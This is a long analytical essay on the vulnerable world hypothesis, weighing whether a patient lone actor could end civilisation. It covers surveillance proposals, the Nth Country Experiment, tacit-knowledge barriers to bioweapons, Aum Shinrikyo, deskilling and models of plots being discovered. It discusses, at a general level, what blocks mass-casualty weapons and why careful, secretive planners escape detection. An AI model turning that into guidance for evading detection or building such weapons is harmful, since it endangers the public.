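Sotos doesn't derive the figure of one in a million from data, and he thinks it is probably too low. But Rose Hadshar's worldwide rate of one terrorist attack a year for every 700,000 people suggests it could be too high. If P were one in a million, capable people would set out to end civilisation about as often as people in general carry out terrorist attacks of any kind, most of which kill nobody.

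In Sotos's defence, P covers every reason someone might end civilisation, including folly, incompetence and badly designed safeguards. Accidents could be more common than malice, and Hadshar's rates don't include them. But one in a million looks pessimistic for deliberate destruction unless people with the relevant skills are unusually dangerous.

The formula also uses the same P for everyone, but nearly all the danger might come from a few people. Sotos calculates that if just one of the 2,755 billionaires had a 15 per cent chance of acting each year, civilisation's median lifetime would fall from 251 years to 4.2. In the extreme case, someone acquires the skills in order to end civilisation. That person's P is close to 1, and civilisation would probably last less than a year once they had the skills.

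This extreme case is the determined planner of the original question. Large numbers matter when each person is very unlikely to act, because many tiny chances add up to a high chance that someone will. Once a person has decided to act, the risk from that person depends only on whether they can become capable. The formula treats ability and intent as unrelated, but intent can lead a patient person to spend decades acquiring the ability.

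Sotos argues that allowing P to vary would only shorten the predicted lifetimes, so his figures are a best case. That holds if people differ around a known average, but not if the average itself is uncertain. Suppose that 30,000 people are capable and that their P is equally likely to be two in a million or zero. Putting the average, one in a million, into the formula gives a 5 per cent chance of surviving a century. But if P is zero there is no danger at all, so the true chance is just over 50 per cent. Nobody knows P to within a factor of ten, and perhaps not to within a factor of a thousand, so the formula makes disaster look much more certain than it is.

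### Do people act independently, and does anything change?

Attacks can inspire other attacks. If attempts came in clusters but their average number per year stayed the same, the gaps between clusters would be longer, so the first catastrophe would tend to come later than Sotos's formula predicts. His model also leaves out responses to near misses. A failed attempt to kill millions would presumably lead governments to restrict access and watch people more closely, which would reduce both N and P.

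N could also grow. Sotos gives a correction for this, in which r is the yearly growth rate:

lifetime with growth = ln(1 + r × lifetime without growth) / r

If the 3,000 capable people increased by 2 per cent a year, the median lifetime would fall from 231 years to about 86. Sotos warns that this version stops making sense over long periods, because the number of capable people would eventually exceed any possible population.

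Better defences would reduce N, because people whose attacks no longer work would no longer count as capable. Sotos doubts that defenders could keep up. They would have to detect an attack, understand it, develop a remedy, produce it in huge quantities, and persuade governments to act before the damage became irreversible. Even if defenders eventually countered each attack, attackers could move on to new ones, so the world might always be vulnerable to something.

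These are good reasons to expect defence to be difficult, but the formula makes the stronger assumption that every attempt ends civilisation. A partial defence might turn a catastrophe into a disaster that most people survive. If defences stopped 99 attempts out of 100 from ending civilisation, its median lifetime with 30,000 capable people would rise from 23 years to 2,300.

### Is destruction getting easier?

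N matters to the question of lone actors only if ordinary people are gaining the ability to do enormous harm. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that they are. He writes that people in the technology world keep warning that small groups and individuals can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes, but that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of them.

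Hanson quotes two people who looked at whether individuals have become more destructive. In 2012, the writer Kevin Kelly claimed that a person working alone today can't kill more people than someone could have 200 or 2,000 years ago. In 2018, the researcher Anders Sandberg plotted an index of how lethal weapons are in theory, which rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But lethality per dollar was about the same for an assault rifle as for nuclear weapons, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

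Kelly's claim is hard to check because nobody kept good records of lone killers 2,000 years ago. It is more plausible than it sounds, because an arsonist in a crowded wooden city could have killed hundreds of people, about as many as the worst lone actors have killed in modern times. If destruction had been getting steadily easier for centuries, the trend should probably be visible by now.

The lack of a trend is good evidence against the idea that individual destructive capability has been rising steadily, as in Yudkowsky's law of mad science. It is much weaker evidence against Bostrom's argument, because his black ball could come as a surprise. In his easy nukes scenario, a chart of what one person could do would have been flat until the year of the discovery.

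Experts can badly misjudge such surprises. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) gives the example of William Leahy, the most senior American military officer at the end of the Second World War. Leahy called the atomic bomb "the biggest fool thing we have ever done" and predicted, as an expert in explosives, that it would never go off. He had taught physics and chemistry and knew a lot about conventional weapons, but that knowledge didn't help him judge a weapon that worked on a different principle.

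Nielsen also imagines a planet where the sand is a metal that burns fiercely and the atmosphere smothers ordinary fires. Its inhabitants would hardly ever see a fire and would find the idea of a planet-wide one ridiculous. Once they understood enough chemistry, any of them could start one. The example shows how a civilisation could be vulnerable for a long time without any reason to suspect it. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations to check that such a planet would behave this way, and even if it would, that wouldn't be evidence of how likely Earth is to hide a similar danger.

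Nielsen argues that there could be a simple way to destroy the world even though it hasn't happened by chance, because random processes have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, even over billions of years, and someone who understands the science doesn't search at random. This argument is reasonable for dangers that require an unusual arrangement, but not for ones that nature produces all the time.

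### Can anyone test the hypothesis?

The opposite view, which Nielsen calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, is that people are extremely unlikely ever to find capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the world remains as loosely governed as it is now. He thinks many technologists accept this without seriously considering the alternative. He held this view for most of his life, but now takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously enough to doubt whether open, aggressive exploration of basic science should continue forever.

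Neither view can be tested in the ordinary way, because both concern all the technologies that people might ever invent, and nobody can examine more than a few of those. Inventing a cheap way to destroy the world would refute the friendly view, but it wouldn't prove that such a discovery had been nearly inevitable. The danger of a technology also depends on everything around it. Fire, for example, is much less dangerous in a city that has fire engines and building codes.

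Nielsen thinks people rely on intuitions from their own field in place of evidence. A physicist has seen simple rules produce shocking results, such as nuclear chain reactions, and finds it easy to believe that more remain undiscovered. An economist has different intuitions. If Nielsen is right, people's confident answers in either direction depend more on their training than on what the world is like.

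Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, argued that it is better to ask how vulnerable the world is than whether the hypothesis is true. In his view, the great powers could not have threatened humanity's survival in 1900 but plausibly could by 1960, at enormous expense. He argued that by 2026 biological engineering had plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller actors at much lower cost. Hanson would want to see data for that last claim. But Nielsen's question is more useful, because a government can make a country less vulnerable without knowing whether the urn contains a black ball.

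### What would protect a vulnerable world?

The obvious protection is to keep track of the few people who want to cause a catastrophe. In *ASI existential risk*, a talk about artificial superintelligence, Nielsen (2025) accepts that most people don't want to blow up the world, but argues that many want power over others and that competition for it would push them towards dangerous technologies. This is a reasonable worry about states and ambitious leaders, but it does little to show that lone actors would be hard to keep track of.

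Bostrom considers reducing the number of people who want mass destruction, and concludes that even halving the apocalyptic residual would lower the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. The reduction is small because nobody knows whether a black ball would require one willing person, a hundred or tens of thousands. Suppose the number is equally likely to fall anywhere across five powers of ten. Halving the residual shifts it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, so it prevents a catastrophe in about 6 per cent of the possible cases. Halving P has a larger effect in Sotos's formula, where it doubles the median lifetime, but that only extends 23 years to 46, and civilisation still ends eventually unless something else changes.

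Bostrom thinks stopping all technological development would be unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself count as an existential catastrophe. But he thinks it makes sense to slow down the most dangerous research and speed up work on protection. A general solution, in his view, would have to address the two weaknesses of the present world. States would need to be able to stop almost anyone from preparing an act of mass destruction, and some form of global governance would have to make every state do it, because a single country that refused could put all the others at risk.

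Bostrom describes a deliberately extreme version of such policing, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones record all the time. Software looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom estimates that at about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of its economic output. He also argues that governments might have to build the system before they knew they needed it, because there might be only hours or days between a dangerous discovery and its first use.

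Even very accurate monitoring would harm many innocent people. Suppose that one person in a million is a real plotter, and that the system catches all of them but wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. In a world of eight billion people, it would flag about eight million innocent people to find 8,000 plotters, or a thousand for each one. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of several great cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. Meeting even that standard would require wrongly flagging no more than one innocent person in 10,000. A system that stopped 99.9 per cent of the plotters would still miss eight, which would be too many if one person were enough to destroy everything.

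Bostrom acknowledges that these powers could protect dictators from rebellion, let an intolerant majority crush unpopular ways of life, and make people afraid to speak freely. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He claims only that protection against a black ball is an additional reason in favour of these powers, not that the benefits outweigh the costs. Hanson objects that Bostrom looks for new benefits of stronger governance without looking as hard for new dangers. He also worries that extreme, unlikely scenarios are a poor basis for policy, since people can invent equally extreme ones in which stronger government causes the disaster.

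Nielsen describes the trade as being safe from the end of the world but living under Big Brother, and doubts that it would be worth it. He wonders whether people could design surveillance with very strong guarantees, so that it stopped catastrophes while leaving everyone at least as free as they are now. He has no design for it yet, and the guarantees would have to hold even if a government wanted to break them.

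Surveillance may not be the only solution, either. A commenter on the forum essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* notes that very good vaccines or protective equipment could also deal with a biological black ball. Nielsen makes a similar point about fire, which societies guard against with safer materials, alarms and building codes, without trying to identify everyone who might misuse a match. These measures, on which the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year by 2014, protect people from accidents as well as malice.

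They might not work against every black ball, and Bostrom is right that some might leave no alternative to close surveillance. But a government that could watch and stop everyone would give its leaders more power than any office-holder has ever had, and office-holders, rather than people acting alone, have caused the largest death tolls in history.

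## What stands between a good plan and a global catastrophe?

Bostrom's black ball is frightening because someone who wanted a catastrophe would have almost nothing left to do. As far as anyone knows, no existing technology is that easy to use. A person with an excellent plan would still need materials that governments control, a great deal of practical skill, a way to find out whether the weapon works and, usually, other people's help. The plan would then have to succeed while governments, doctors and ordinary people tried to stop it.

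Suppose a determined person has a 30 per cent chance of getting past each of these five obstacles. The chance of getting past all five is 0.3^5, or about 0.24 per cent. If good planning guaranteed getting past one of them, the total would rise only to about 0.8 per cent. To have an even chance overall, the person would need about an 87 per cent chance at each obstacle.

These figures are invented, and multiplying them assumes the obstacles are independent, which they aren't quite. Someone talented enough to get past one is probably better than average at the others, and good planning helps a little with all five. The calculation therefore understates what an exceptional person could do, but it shows that a nearly perfect plan can still be very unlikely to work.

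### How far can planning alone get?

In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California ran an experiment that comes close to answering this question. Four countries had nuclear weapons, and officials called whichever country would be next the "Nth country". According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the laboratory asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a "credible" nuclear weapon from published sources. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could communicate with their supervisors about the project only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression.

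The Nth Country Experiment took three years instead of the planned one. At the end, a State Department official wrote that the physicists had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design". Dobson later recalled that James Frank, a senior weapons designer at Livermore, told them their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

In *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) argues that people make too much of the experiment. Censors removed most of the official report, including its conclusions about whether the design would work. In the surviving passages, two reviewers wrote that the laboratory's own calculations disagreed with the young physicists' figures and that confidence in the predicted yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein guesses that the bomb would have produced a few kilotons at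 most, if it had gone off at all. Documents released since then show that Frank told officials at the time that the experiment had been a success, which somewhat favours the designers, but the technical evidence is still secret.

Even if the design was good, the physicists had worked only on paper and never had to obtain, make or assemble anything. They assumed that their imaginary country would supply the factories and workshops. The plant to make the nuclear material would have cost about $60 million, or close to $600 million in today's money, and would have needed several hundred people to run it.

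Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. Selden, who became chief scientist of the US Air Force, said decades later that a terrorist group could build a nuclear weapon if it was "really technically savvy" and had "a lot of resources". Those conditions rule out almost every lone actor. The experiment is good evidence that a few very able people can make a lot of progress by thinking, and it gives a rough idea of how much work remains after that.

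### Controlled materials

Fissile material is still the largest obstacle to making a nuclear weapon, and a lone actor can't get round it by being clever. The equipment for producing the material has few other uses, so governments have a good chance of noticing anyone who acquires it.

Biology is different because hospitals, universities and companies use much of the same equipment for ordinary purposes. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, thinks this difference has misled governments. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, she argues that analysts applied to biology an assumption that suited nuclear weapons, that whoever has the material is most of the way to having a weapon. Because the ingredients were available, they concluded that biological weapons must be easy to make.

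Equipment is of little use to people who don't know how to work it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives the example of Libya, which bought nuclear technology on the black market. The purchase caused great alarm when other governments found out, but much of the equipment was still in its delivery crates. Some parts were missing, and Libya had nobody who could make them or run the machines.

### Practical skill

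Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and from each other, and that written instructions don't fully convey. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described it by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) divides it into three kinds, based on the work of the sociologist Harry Collins. Some tacit knowledge could be written down, but nobody has been able or willing to. Some is physical, such as a feel for how hard to press. The rest is spread across teams of people with different specialities, and no single member has all of it.

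In 2002, American researchers built a virus from its published genetic sequence, and many people feared that terrorists could do the same by following the researchers' published account. Kathleen Vogel discusses the case in *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal. She found that one step depended on knowing from practice how a preparation should look when it was ready. Others who tried to repeat the experiment without that knowledge failed, even with the written protocol and free access to the materials.

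Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also describes a young scientist from Belgium who spent about a year in the American laboratory learning this step. He eventually succeeded but couldn't do it again after going home, perhaps because of an unmeasured difference in local conditions.

Weapons programmes had the same trouble on a larger scale. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and a colleague interviewed people who had worked in the American and Soviet biological programmes. When the Soviet Union opened a new laboratory in the 1970s, it hired leading researchers and had experienced weapons scientists train them, but they still needed about five years to learn the work. The American programme started without such teachers, and its veterans told her they needed about two decades to feel they knew enough. Knowledge also transferred poorly between projects, so a team that switched approaches had to start learning again almost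 from the beginning.

When an interviewer asked a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could do what his programme had done, he said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the stages one at a time. At each one he thought of more knowledge or another kind of expert that they would need, and by the end he had decided that it wasn't so simple. Veterans of the American programme changed their minds in the same way. Experts may underestimate how hard such work is for others, because people who have a skill often forget that they had to learn it.

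*Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) concluded from such cases that even a programme with the right information and expertise can fail. The Soviet programme lasted about sixty years and cost an estimated $35 billion, but fell well short of its aims.

These programmes are an imperfect guide to what a lone actor could do. Their goal was reliable weapons for armies, and someone who wanted to cause a single catastrophe might settle for less. Some of the delay came from bureaucracy and bad management, which a person working alone would avoid. But whole teams needed those five years and two decades, and a lone actor would have to learn every team member's job.

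### Testing without being noticed

Wellerstein thinks the hardest part of designing a nuclear weapon is having any confidence that it will work. The American and Soviet governments had that confidence because they had carried out more than 1,700 test explosions between them. A lone actor could not run such tests, and nobody can rehearse a global catastrophe. At best, the planner could test parts of the scheme on a small scale and hope they would work together on a large one.

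A good plan often fails even when nobody has to work in secret. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that pharmaceutical companies, which have expert staff and can legally run trials, sometimes spend 15 years on a drug that turns out not to work. Former weapons scientists told her that their biggest problems started when they began making things.

Another difficulty is knowing whether the goal is possible. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists reported measurements of sapphire crystals so good that Western scientists suspected them of making the numbers up. Part of the method was to hang the crystal from a greased thread. After the Soviet Union broke up, a Russian physicist visited a British laboratory and showed his hosts that grease from human skin worked better than the animal fat they had been using. His hosts still took about a year to match his results, but they kept trying because they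 had seen him do it.

Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden had a similar advantage, since they knew before they started that an atomic bomb could work. Someone attempting an unprecedented catastrophe would not know whether their idea could work. After each failure, they would have to guess whether they had carried it out badly or the idea itself was wrong. More tests would help settle the question, but each would give neighbours, colleagues or the police another chance to notice something.

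### The help of other people

Many advanced projects need more kinds of skill than one person has. Vogel describes how ten researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American research centre, spent several years building the genome of a small bacterium with help from three companies. Tucker explains in *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?* that such a team's shared skill is particularly hard to move to another laboratory because it depends on people who are used to working together.

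A plotter who recruits helpers will find it hard to keep the project both secret and competent. Scientists solve problems by talking to each other, often by chance and often with people outside their own speciality. A secret project keeps its members apart, so someone with a problem may never talk to the colleague who could solve it. It also has to choose people who will keep the secret. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that the Iraqi government replaced competent scientists with loyal ones, and that a dentist ran one of the facilities in South Africa's biological programme because the programme's head trusted him.

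Lone actors don't have to worry about informers, but they have only their own time and labor, and nobody to tell them when they have misunderstood something.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best test of these obstacles outside government. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* traces the cult to a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in three other countries. Asahara at first taught that his followers could prevent a coming apocalypse, then that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. The last change seems to have followed Japan's 1990 parliamentary elections, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

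Aum spent millions more on weapons. Some of its projects were fantasies, such as enormous mirrors in space, and several members went to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's archive for plans for an earthquake machine. Its work on biological and chemical weapons was more serious. The head of the biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then virology at university, and another senior member was a doctor.

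The cult repeatedly attempted biological attacks between 1990 and 1993, but these are not known to have harmed anyone. One member fell into a vat of what the cult believed was a deadly poison and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. Aum succeeded in making a nerve gas, which it released in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The subway attack killed 13 people, or 14 counting a woman who died of her injuries in 2020, and made thousands ill. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) gives a total of 20 deaths for the two attacks, and ten million deaths would be 500,000 times as many.

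*Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) drew on interviews and letters from the cult's former leaders, some of them on death row, to find out why it had achieved so little of what it wanted. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the project, attributed much of the biological programme's failure to a lack of hands-on experience. The programme's head had trained in the wrong branch of biology. Senior members also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, so he often based decisions on false information.

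Fear of the police did surprising damage to the cult's weapons programme, even though Danzig's team thought the Japanese police had been "remarkably lax". Bleek reports that when neighbours complained about a foul smell during one attempted attack, officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Yet when police arrested three leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult assumed a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities. It shelved its programmes several times for similar reasons.

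Bleek finds "both comfort and concern" in the story. The comfort is that Aum faced a series of obstacles, and if it had overcome the one that probably stopped its biological work, the next would very likely have stopped it. Asahara eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. The concern is that much of the failure came from bungling, which a more competent group might avoid, and that the cult kept returning to the idea after each disappointment. Danzig compared the danger from such cults to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but one is loaded.

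People disagree about how much scientific talent Aum had. Bleek credits it with some relevant expertise, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says its staff had no usable biological knowledge. If she is right, the cult's failure is strong evidence about what well-funded amateurs can do but little evidence about what experts can do.

Aum is also a poor test of planning. It had money, followers and the will to kill on a huge scale, but it was impulsive and easily distracted, and its leaders were arrested only about five years after the election. The planner in the original question would be careful and could spend decades preparing. Aum's failure shows that wealth and fanaticism are not enough, but not that a patient planner with good judgement would fail too.

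### What happens once the harm begins?

The last obstacle is that other people react, so a method that depends on surprise can stop working very quickly. On 11 September 2001, the hijackers' plan worked on three planes. Passengers on the fourth learned by telephone what had happened to the others and fought back, and their plane crashed in a field less than an hour and a half after the first one struck New York.

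Nobody could attack everywhere at once, so the harm would almost certainly have to spread after the first attack to reach the whole world. Spreading takes time, during which health workers can treat people, governments can close borders, and everyone else can stay at home. Kallenborn and Ackerman write that natural limits and our ability to respond together make it hard for any disease to wipe out humanity.

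Ten million deaths is a much lower threshold than extinction. The World Health Organization estimates that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the COVID-19 pandemic. This happened despite a worldwide government response and vaccinations that began within a year of scientists identifying the virus. Those deaths came to about 0.2 per cent of the world's population, partly because the virus killed only a small share of the people it infected. The pandemic suggests that responses protect much better against extinction than against ten million deaths, though it doesn't show that anyone could cause such a pandemic on purpose.

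A planner can prepare for some reactions but can't control them. Defenders can also recover from their mistakes, whereas a lone actor who is found out will probably not get a second attempt.

### Does new technology remove the obstacles?

The main reply is that the skill barrier may not last. Tools and services can let less skilled people do what once took experts, a process called deskilling. Tucker notes that undergraduates and even advanced school students can now use several genetic techniques that specialists once found demanding. The physicist Christopher Chyba expects more of the field to become this accessible as companies automate it and sell it as a finished product. Some biologists are trying to bring this about through synthetic biology, which aims to make living things easier to engineer. The political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye described synthetic biology as "a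 sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge".

Vogel contrasts two views of how fast biotechnology advances. In the "revolution" view, it becomes steadily cheaper, more powerful and more widely available, and the danger rises with it. The "evolution" view comes from social scientists who followed particular inventions for 20 or 30 years. They found that few succeeded, and those that did typically took about 35 years to mature. Vogel favours the evolution view, although the studies looked at commercial products rather than weapons.

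Sceptics also argue that new tools create problems that take new forms of expertise to solve, a view George Mason University (2024) attributes to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. A machine may automate one step and leave the user to work out what went wrong in the others, and a beginner can't tell whether the mistake was the machine's or their own. Jefferson and colleagues compare this to aircraft. Manufacturers build airliners from standard, well-understood parts, but that doesn't mean any member of the public can build and fly one.

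An international competition in which student teams engineer living cells is weaker evidence that biology has become easy than people often suggest. The teams get a lot of help from their professors, and the students with biological training do most of the laboratory work. One student who had hoped to learn some laboratory work gave up after a few weeks because there wasn't enough time to master the basics.

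Past predictions of deskilling have often been wrong. Tucker cites the historian Helen Anne Curry, who studied attempts between 1925 and 1955 to create new plants with radiation and chemicals. Promoters said that amateur gardeners would soon be doing this at home. Amateurs never adopted the methods, although they did produce new roses and orchids. Promoters have a reason to exaggerate such claims, and security officials may take them at face value. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014) observe in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* that synthetic biologists promote deskilling as a benefit, and that security officials fear it because they believe what the biologists say.

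The sceptics are right that no tool does everything, but that doesn't show that the total skill required stays the same, because a new tool can create some problems and still save far more work than it adds. In the aircraft comparison, nobody builds an airliner alone, but thousands of amateurs have built small aeroplanes from kits and flown them, which no engineer could have done in 1900.

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that AI helps mainly with work on a computer and that hands-on skill is still a substantial barrier, though some researchers think people overstate that barrier.

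If an attempt has a 30 per cent chance of getting past each of the five obstacles, its overall chance of success is 0.24 per cent. Deskilling that removed the obstacles one at a time would raise that chance to 0.8, 2.7, 9 and then 30 per cent, with almost all of the increase coming from the last two removals. If this is roughly right, tools could become much better for decades while attempts kept failing, and the record of failures would give little warning that the risk was rising.

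### Which obstacles give way to patience?

Patience helps most with personal skill, which a lone actor could spend decades acquiring, but practical skill fades without use. Vogel's earlier paper, *Bioweapons proliferation* (2006), examined how much of their ability former Soviet weapons scientists might lose over time. A lone actor who had to master several specialities in turn would be losing skill in the earlier ones while learning the later ones.

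A patient person can run small tests and wait between them, but Schneier's point that slow planners are more likely to get caught also applies to testing.

Extra time does little to help one person replace a large workforce. If a project needs 300 people for a year, one person would need six working lives of fifty years each to put in the same hours. Some work also has to happen in different places at the same time, which one person can't do however long they have. Waiting doesn't make controlled materials available unless the controls weaken. Defenders can use the extra years too, usually with far more money.

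Better tools could reduce most of these obstacles, including the need for helpers, but a planner who waited for other people to invent them would have no control over when they arrived or which obstacles they removed.

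## How much would unlimited time add?

Extra time mainly gives a planner the chance to fail and try again. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of working. The chance that all ten work is 0.8^10, or 11 per cent. If the planner can try each step up to three times, with the same 80 per cent chance on each try, a step fails only when all three tries do. The chance of that is 0.2^3, or 0.8 per cent, so the chance that the whole plan works rises to 0.992^10, or 92 per cent.

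This large gain depends on failures doing no lasting damage. If each failed try had an even chance of ending the plan, because somebody noticed or the planner got hurt, three tries at each step would give only a 30 per cent chance of completing it. Some steps also allow only one try. With three tries at each of the first nine steps and one at the last, the chance would be 74 per cent, even if failures did no lasting damage.

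The calculation also assumes that a second try is as likely to work as the first. That is reasonable if the first failed through clumsiness or bad luck, but not if the idea behind the step is wrong. If every failure came from a wrong idea, the chance of success would still be 11 per cent after three tries.

Retries help much less when the steps are hard. With a 10 per cent chance per try, three tries at each of ten steps give a chance of about one in 470,000 of completing all ten. A planner with no limit on tries would need about a hundred. If each took six months, the work would take about fifty years, and the planner would have to keep all of the roughly ninety failures from attracting attention.

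A planner with more time could also accumulate more money. Someone who saved $10,000 a year and earned 5 per cent above inflation would have about $1.2 million after forty years. At the same return, a planner who didn't age could invest $10,000 once and after 236 years have a billion dollars, which Sotos considered as a possible price of ending civilisation. However, few fortunes last two centuries, because of wars, taxes and bad investments.

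### Success has to come before discovery

Each extra year also gives other people another chance to find out, and gives the planner another chance to lose interest. Let s be the yearly rate at which success arrives, and h the yearly rate at which discovery or abandonment ends the plan. If both rates stay constant, the chance that the plan is still going after t years is e^(−(s + h)t). Multiplying this by s gives the rate of success at time t, and adding up that rate over the first T years gives:

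P(success within T years) = s / (s + h) × (1 − e^(−(s + h)T))

The part in brackets approaches 1 as T grows, so even with unlimited time the chance of success is s / (s + h). The plan must eventually end one way or the other, and s / (s + h) is the share of endings that are successes.

Suppose s is 0.1 per cent and h is 2 per cent. These rates are invented for illustration, since nobody knows the real ones. The chance of success is then 2.7 per cent within 40 years and 4.8 per cent with unlimited time. The table keeps s at 0.1 per cent and varies h.

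| Yearly rate of discovery or abandonment (h) | Success within 40 years | Success with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 0.2 per cent | 3.8 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 2.7 per cent | 4.8 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 0.5 per cent |

An h of 2 per cent reduces the chance of success by about a third for someone with an ordinary lifespan, and turns certain success into probable failure for someone who never ages. People who think that unlimited time would make a catastrophe inevitable are assuming, perhaps without realising it, that h is zero. They are also assuming that s is above zero, because more time doesn't help if a task is impossible for one person.

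The rates would not stay constant. A planner might do nothing for a century while other people's inventions raised s from 0.1 to 2 per cent a year. If h stayed at 2 per cent, the planner would have about a 14 per cent chance of still being committed and undiscovered after the wait, and then a one-in-two chance of succeeding. The overall chance would be 6.8 per cent, only slightly better than starting straight away. Better defences could easily cancel the gain by lowering s again.

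### How often do other people find out?

*Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) examined how 119 lone terrorists behaved before they attacked and found that their attacks were rarely sudden or impulsive. Other people generally knew about the person's grievance, extremist views or intention to use violence.

*Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) looked more closely at 55 cases from Europe and North America, most of them from the earlier study. Preparations typically began months or even years before the attack. Some 86 per cent of the attackers had told others about their extremist convictions, 58 per cent had given someone the impression that they were involved in something suspicious and possibly violent, and 26 per cent had revealed specific intentions. The authorities suspected 27 per cent of them of involvement in terrorism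 while they were still preparing. Only about a quarter took steps to keep their plot secret.

Of the 55, 74 per cent carried out an attack, and the authorities arrested the rest at an advanced stage of preparation. Setting s / (s + h) equal to 74 per cent makes h about a third of s. If the plots lasted two years on average, which is a guess, h would be about 13 per cent a year. With that h, someone with an s of 0.1 per cent a year would have a 0.8 per cent chance of ever succeeding.

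This estimate of h could be too high or too low. Schuurman and colleagues chose the cases with the most information about planning and preparation, so their sample probably includes too many people who left an obvious trail, which would inflate h. But the sample includes nobody who gave up, and counting such people would raise h. The attacks were also far simpler than anything that could kill millions, and a more complicated plan might give others more to notice.

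The FBI's study of lone offenders covered 52 attacks in the United States. The Department of Justice gives the study period as 1972 to 2015, and HSToday reports that 33 of the attacks were fatal and killed 258 people. According to WaterISAC's *FBI Report on Lone Offender Terrorism*, someone else knew about the offender's research, planning or preparation in a quarter of the cases. In every case, someone had expressed concern about the offender's behaviour before the attack.

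All 52 attacks still went ahead, which shows that people can worry about someone for a long time without preventing an attack. The study left out plots that the police stopped, so it can't show how often concern leads to an arrest. In the formula, h should include only discoveries that end the plan, and these are much rarer than suspicions.

### A few careful people could matter most

The planner in the original question would presumably be more careful than the average terrorist. Schuurman and colleagues regard Breivik and Kaczynski as exceptions who were unusually capable and good at keeping secrets, and they warn that such people may be the most dangerous and the hardest to find. Kaczynski avoided arrest throughout his 17-year campaign, which suggests that a careful person's h can be well below 13 per cent. The FBI caught him only after newspapers published the manifesto he wanted people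 to read and his brother recognised the writing.

If people differ this much, using an average h can greatly understate the danger. Suppose half of all ageless planners are careless, with an h of 20 per cent, and half are careful, with an h of 0.2 per cent. Putting the average h of about 10 per cent into the formula gives a 1 per cent chance of success, but the true average chance of success is 17 per cent, because the careful half succeed a third of the time. We can therefore learn rather little about the rare person who would matter most from good statistics about typical lone actors.

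Even a careful person has to stay committed. Schuurman and colleagues treat motivation as something that depends on a person's circumstances and can fade. They argue that most people can't sustain the drive to act unless they believe they can succeed. A plan with a one in a thousand chance of success each year would offer very little encouragement. Many of the 55 also seem to have started gathering the means for an attack before deciding exactly what to do, and some may have chosen an aim to fit what they could manage. Someone who held on to one enormous goal for decades with little sign of progress would be very unusual.

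Loss of resolve could be the largest part of h, but it is the hardest part to measure because someone who quietly drops a plan usually leaves no record. The planner in the original question is determined by definition. That is fair in a thought experiment, but it excludes what may be one of the main reasons real plans of this kind don't last.

### Why working alone protects a plan and limits it

Recruiting helpers would raise s, but every helper is another person who might talk. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled this risk in order to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. Suppose that N people know a secret and that each has a chance p of revealing it in any one year, whether deliberately or by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as a yearly rate,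 so the chance L that the secret comes out within t years is:

L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

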